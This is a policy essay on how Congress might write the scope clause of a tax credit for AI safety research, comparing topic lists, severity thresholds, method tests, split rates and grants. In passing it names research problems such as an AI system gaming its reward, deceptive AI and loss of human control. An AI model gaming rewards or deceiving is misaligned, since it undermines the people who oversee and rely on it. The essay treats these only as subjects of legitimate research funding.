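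The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates showed that paying polluters to pollute less can attract more firms into a dirty industry and so increase total pollution. An AI safety credit of plausible size is unlikely to have much of this effect. A credit of $25 million, for example, is about 0.13% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in nine months, which is too little to motivate anyone to start a frontier AI company.

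The moral objection is harder to dismiss. A broad credit could pay companies to find out whether they are breaking civil-rights law, which most people think they should do at their own expense, while a narrow credit could pay them to control dangers that would not exist if they had built less powerful systems. The usual reply is that the public benefits from the research either way, and that only the developers have full access to their most advanced models. That is a reasonable argument for funding the research, but not for making taxpayers, rather than the companies, fund it.

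Congress could make the industry pay instead, either by taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose, or by charging a levy that funds the credit. Economists call this pairing of a levy and a credit a "feebate". Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on computing and pay a levy of 0.25% of that, which raises $50 million in total. The first spends $150 million on qualifying research and the second $50 million. At 25%, their credits are $37.5 million and $12.5 million, which uses up the levy exactly. The first developer gains $12.5 million, the second loses the same amount, and taxpayers pay only the cost of running the scheme.

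A levy would largely answer the objection that the credit rewards the industry, but it would also divide the industry. Developers that do more safety research would have a reason to back the bill, while those that do less would have a reason to fight it or to demand a scope broad enough to include their existing work. Republicans who accepted the credit as a tax cut might also withdraw their support if it came with a new tax.

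## Ways to write the scope clause

A coalition that supports a safety credit must still agree on a few sentences defining what the credit covers that an IRS inspector can apply to a research budget. Drafters have at least five options.

| Design | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| List of topics | "Qualifying research means research on AI governance, AI security, AI safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy or human-AI collaboration." |
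| Severity threshold | "Qualifying research means research whose main purpose is to reduce the risk that an AI system will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident." |
| Method test | "Qualifying research means experiments in computer science or engineering that resolve uncertainty about how to test, explain or restrict an AI system's behaviour, whatever harm that behaviour might cause." |
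| Split rates | "The credit is 25% for research on AI-assisted weapons, AI cyberattacks and loss of human control, including technical methods for preventing them. It is 10% for research on discrimination, privacy and effects on users, including social science. The 10% credit may not exceed one-third of the 25% credit." |
| Narrow credit with grants | "The credit is 25% for research on AI-assisted weapons, AI cyberattacks and loss of human control, including technical methods for preventing them. The Treasury shall pay $50 million a year into a fund for independent institutions that study discrimination, privacy, governance, social effects or AI welfare." |

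The first clause uses the eight headings from the plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and the second borrows California's casualty and damage figures. Seven projects show how the designs differ:

- a hiring-bias audit, in which a company calculates its tool's selection rates each year because New York City requires it
- an interpretability method that removes racial signals from a model, like the one Karvonen and Marks tested
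- a differentially private training run, like the one that produced Google's VaultGemma
- a study of teenagers' reliance on chatbots, based on a survey and a four-week experiment
- a policy paper by a developer's staff on who should be liable when an AI agent causes damage
- a model-preference experiment, like the one with rooms and coins
- a new dangerous-capability test, which measures how much a model helps volunteers plan a biological attack

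| Project | List of topics | Severity threshold | Method test | Split rates | Narrow credit with grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-bias audit | Yes | No | No | 10% | Neither |
| Removing racial signals | Yes | Disputed | Yes | 10% or 25% | Credit or grant |
| Private training run | Yes | No | Yes | 10% | Grant |
| Teenagers and chatbots | Uncertain | No | No | 10% | Grant |
| Liability paper | Probably | Only if about catastrophes | No | Nothing | Grant, if outsiders write it |
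| Model preferences | Probably not | No | Probably | Nothing | Grant |
| Dangerous-capability test | Probably | Yes | In part | 25% | Credit |

Two of the clauses would pay for the New York audit, which the company has to do anyway. Companies may soon have to run dangerous-capability tests anyway, too. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies. Under any of the five designs, Congress could exclude "any test that a law, regulation or government order requires". A company could still claim the credit for inventing a better test.

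### A list of topics

A list of subjects is the easiest design to use. A company's tax department can match projects to headings, and an inspector doesn't have to estimate how large a future disaster might be. But a heading describes only a subject, so it covers a routine audit as well as a new way of finding bias.

ARI's list also doesn't name dangerous-capability tests in any of its eight headings, although Haykel would require every claimant to publish a plan for evaluating its models as they become more powerful. A developer would have to claim for such a test under "AI safety", which the memo describes as work on robustness and fail-safe mechanisms. An official would probably accept the claim, but eligibility for some of the most important catastrophic-risk research shouldn't depend on a generous interpretation.

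Lists also go out of date. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues named five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, including how to stop a system from gaming its reward and how to supervise it when human attention is scarce. Both problems are still central. But a law that listed only those five would not mention weapons advice from chatbots or people's emotional reliance on them.

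A more detailed list would probably go out of date sooner. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Experts gave high ratings to monitoring AI agents and to studying how agents interact, but neither has its own heading on the list ARI published two months earlier.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting the Treasury and the IRS consult NIST, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies about definitions. This would keep the definitions current without a vote in Congress, but changes in an agency's political vocabulary could then affect which research qualifies for the credit.

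### A threshold of harm

A severity threshold excludes most ordinary product work, but the number chosen is partly arbitrary. O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm as the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion. Their dollar figure is ten times California's figure for damage.

Their survey also shows how hard it is to apply a threshold to research. They asked specialists how strongly they agreed that solving the problems in an area would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 responded, rating an average of about five areas each. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow scored 5 out of 5, but only three people rated it. Monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 from nine people.

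Forecasting an AI model's abilities is useful for safety because developers can prepare for a dangerous ability before it appears. It also helps them decide which larger model to build next. A tax credit with a severity threshold could therefore, with safety experts' support, subsidise research that makes AI more capable.

General methods would cause the most arguments. Karvonen and Marks used subtraction to find a direction for race in a model's activations, and researchers can find one for honesty the same way, by comparing honest and dishonest statements. A developer could therefore describe the hiring study as a step towards controlling deceptive AI, and an inspector who doubted this claim would have to argue about the researchers' main purpose.

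The study of teenagers fails for a different reason, because suicides linked to heavy chatbot use would not be a single incident.

Safety researchers often experiment on small models because they are cheap and open, so a credit that also copied California's computing threshold would exclude much of their work. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Training VaultGemma took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/300 of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token (a word or part of a word).

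One conjunction can change the scope. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the casualty threshold and the law's three kinds of dangerous conduct as four alternatives, but the statute requires the threshold as well as the conduct. If Congress copied the summary, research on a model that stole $500 without human oversight would qualify for the credit.

### A test of method

The existing research credit already has a method test. Research must rely on science or engineering and aim to remove uncertainty. According to the IRS, uncertainty exists if the information available to the company does not establish whether it can develop or improve a product, how to do so, or what the right design is. The yearly hiring audit fails this test because the way to calculate a selection rate is well known.

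A safety credit needs a narrower test, because research on making models more capable also uses computer science to resolve uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues offer a starting point in their survey, which included only technical work that acts on or around a model, such as changing its behaviour, evaluating it or controlling access to it. They left out governance and the social side of AI to keep the survey manageable, and suggested that later surveys could cover them.

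The method test has a political advantage because the inspector doesn't ask whether an administration regards the result as fairness or as ideology. The edit that removes racial signals qualifies either way, as does a new method for measuring political slant. The model-preference experiment probably qualifies too, without Congress having to mention AI welfare.

Even the technical part can be difficult. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team first ran many smaller experiments to predict how model size, training time and noise would affect performance. They then trained the final model on 2,048 chips, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, was within 1% of their forecast. The smaller experiments clearly resolved an uncertainty, but an inspector might regard the expensive final run as production, since the team already knew roughly how well the model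 would perform.

The team could reply that it did not know whether the privacy protection would work in practice. It tested about a million samples of training text by giving the model the first 50 tokens and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. The team detected no memorised text, whereas earlier Gemma models without differential privacy all showed some. But the model answered only 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Better methods could reduce that loss of accuracy, so plenty of uncertain research remains to subsidise.

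The test's main weakness is the phrase "restrict an AI system's behaviour", which could cover training a chatbot to follow a customer's instructions. The test also excludes the study of teenagers, and perhaps the volunteer trial in the dangerous-capability test, because both measure human behaviour.

### Different rates and capped shares

Congress has already put several categories into one credit. In the version of section 41 in OpenJurist's *26 USC 41*, the research credit is the sum of three amounts, each at 20%. A company can claim the credit for ordinary research only on spending above a base amount, but it can claim the credit on the full amount it pays to an energy research consortium. A company with a base of $9 million that spends $10 million on ordinary research receives $200,000, the same as it would receive for paying $1 million to an energy consortium.

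A safety credit could openly set different rates for different kinds of research. Under the sample clause, the developer that spends $40 million a year on alignment, $20 million on fairness and $140 million on privacy would receive $10 million for its alignment research, assuming all of it qualifies for the 25% rate. The other $160 million would earn $16 million at 10%, but the cap reduces this to $3.3 million. The total is $13.3 million, compared with $50 million if everything earned 25%.

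The developer's existing privacy budget is more than enough to reach the cap, so another dollar of fairness research earns no credit. Another dollar of alignment research earns 25 cents directly and raises the cap by 8.3 cents, for an effective rate of about 33%. Supporters of catastrophic-risk research might like that, but supporters of fairness research would have gained a category that gives this company no reason to do more fairness research. A separate cap for privacy would help.

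Companies would also argue over which rate applies to each project. A $2 million interpretability project would receive $500,000 at the higher rate and $200,000 at the lower one. A severity threshold causes the same dispute over general methods, but less money is at stake here because a company that loses still receives the lower credit.

Legislators would set the rates, and interest groups would lobby for their own categories. But legislators who could never agree on what "safety" means may be able to compromise on a percentage.

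### A narrow credit with grants

Grants suit some of the seven projects better than others. An independent university could study teenagers or write about liability for a modest sum, without a developer's conflict of interest. Large-scale privacy research would need much bigger grants or free access to government computers, because a private training run on 2,048 chips uses about 49,000 chip-hours a day. Even at an assumed $1 per chip-hour, a $250,000 grant would pay for only five days.

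The sample clause requires the Treasury to pay because weaker wording might not lead to any payment. When Congress authorises a grant programme, it usually has to vote separately to fund it. A company can claim a tax credit without waiting for such a vote.

The tax benefits that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want to recapture from unsafe developers could also fund grants. But that income would be unpredictable, and there would be none in years when no developer had to repay a benefit.

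An interpretability project could qualify for both the credit and a grant. PolicyRisk notes in its summary that Section 41 already excludes research that someone else pays for. The same rule would stop a company from collecting twice for the same work.

### One credit and two goals

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave the classic argument against using one policy for several purposes. His 1952 rule is that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has goals. Schader, Lampkin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of multi-target policy instruments in agri-environmental policy mixes*, explain that the rule comes from simple algebra. Each goal is an equation and each instrument is an unknown, and a system with more equations than unknowns has a solution only by coincidence.

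Suppose Congress wants $20 million of new catastrophic-risk research and $10 million of new fairness research. Companies already spend $100 million on each. Each percentage point of credit adds $0.4 million of catastrophic-risk research and $1 million of fairness research. If *c* is a single rate, in percentage points, for both:

*0.4 × c = 20, so c = 50*

*1 × c = 10, so c = 10*

The rate can't be both 50% and 10%. Two separate rates solve the problem:

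| Credit rate | New catastrophic-risk research | New fairness research | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for both | $4 million | $10 million | $21.4 million |
| 50% for both | $20 million | $50 million | $135 million |
| 50% for catastrophic risk, 10% for fairness | $20 million | $10 million | $71 million |

Congress must also be able to change one instrument without changing the other. If the law always set the fairness rate at half the catastrophic-risk rate, Congress would have only one instrument. A 50% rate for catastrophic risk would then mean a 25% rate for fairness, and $25 million of new fairness research instead of $10 million. The one-third cap in the sample clause has a similar defect, because raising the higher rate also raises the cap.

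Schader and colleagues show that a policy with several goals can be consistent with Tinbergen's rule, which people often misread as requiring every policy to have only one goal. Such a policy can be part of an efficient mix if the mix contains enough independent instruments, and it can be the cheapest choice if it achieves its goals together for less than separate policies would. Their example is payments to organic farmers, which are meant to help soil, water and wildlife.

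Shared methods could give an AI credit the same advantage. Funding one interpretability project that helps detect both racial bias and deception is cheaper than funding two separate projects. Congress could combine a credit for technical methods that serve both goals with grants for fairness research that needs interviews or surveys. It would then have two instruments for two goals, even though the credit serves both. The argument does not extend to the yearly hiring audit, which shares almost no methods with research on controlling AI.

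Administrative savings are less certain. Inspectors can check a complete ban on synthetic pesticides more easily than a limit on their use, and can check several environmental rules in one visit. But Schader and colleagues cite evidence from two German states that organic payments cost about as much to administer as a set of separate measures.

del Rio and Howlett (2013), in *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design*, think the rule has little use outside the simplest cases, since governments usually add new policies to old ones. American civil-rights law already gives companies a reason to reduce discrimination, so the fairness goal has at least one instrument before Congress passes any credit. A case for adding another has to rest on what the existing law fails to achieve.

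Counting the goals is also difficult, as *Instrument Mixes for Environmental Policy* (Braathen, 2007) found in detailed studies. Catastrophic risk could be one goal, or three if weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control need different treatment. The rule can show that one rate will probably miss two targets, but not which targets deserve public money.

### A test for borderline cases

Every version of the scope clause leaves some projects in doubt. The most useful wording for them comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. To count research papers, ETO needed a definition of AI safety research that different people could apply consistently. It defined the field as research that helps AI systems in real use do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects. A paper's main subject must be "directly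 and proximately related" to that aim.

ETO's examples make the test clearer. A paper on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably pass, but one arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory would probably fail, even if it might influence how someone later defines fairness. Research that makes AI more accurate in general would probably fail, although accuracy can make a system more reliable. A paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments would probably fail too.

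Applied to the seven projects, the test gives a mixture that none of the five clauses produces:

- The hiring audit, the removal of racial signals and the dangerous-capability test would pass, because they concern the behaviour of a system in use.
- The private training run would probably fail, since ETO excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning. Google could argue for an exception because a deployed model can leak its training data directly.
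- The study of teenagers could pass if it tested how a chatbot's design affects reliance, but not if it examined the long-term effects of AI on adolescence.
- The liability paper would probably fail, because it is about incentives for developers rather than how to make a system safe.
- The model-preference experiment has no clear place, and ETO tells its readers to exclude a paper when its relevance is unclear.

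ETO deliberately made its definition broad, so Congress would have to change its aim to create a narrow credit. The clause could require research to be "directly and proximately related to preventing AI-assisted weapons attacks, AI cyberattacks or loss of human control". The hiring study would not qualify as it stands, but it could if the researchers also tested whether their method worked on deception. To establish the connection, a company would have to run an experiment, which is much harder to fake than a sentence about future systems.

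The wording would not end all disputes. American courts have argued about the meaning of "proximate cause" for more than a century, and ETO accepts that informed people could draw the boundary of its own definition differently. ETO's staff revised that definition several times while testing it on real papers. The IRS could do the same with sample projects and publish the results before companies made their first claims.

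### Expiry and review

Americans for Responsible Innovation would end its proposed credit after ten years unless Congress renews it. It says this would give companies enough time to plan their investments and encourage Congress to review the credit as technology changes, though a shorter period would prompt that review sooner.

Ten years is a long time in AI. Hashim and colleagues object to an 18-month delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect, because models are improving so quickly. Arbel suggests updating the safety criteria for his proposed consumer credit every six or twelve months. He also thinks Congress could raise research subsidies if AI keeps advancing rapidly and limit them if progress stalls.

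An expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious review either. Congress created the general research credit in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. Its rule on rented computers still doesn't suit modern AI research, according to Bloomberg Tax.

Separate dates for the credit's expiry and the review of its scope clause would serve ARI's two purposes better than a single date. The credit could last ten years, while an independent body reviewed the clause every two years. Any change would apply only to new projects, so a company that started a three-year study under the old wording could finish it without losing the credit.

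The reviewers would need more than a total cost. Companies could report their spending on each kind of research separately, including for the years before the credit began, so that reviewers could see which kinds grew faster afterwards. The reviewers would also need a sample of rejected claims. If inspectors kept refusing interpretability projects that specialists considered valuable, Congress would know which words to change.
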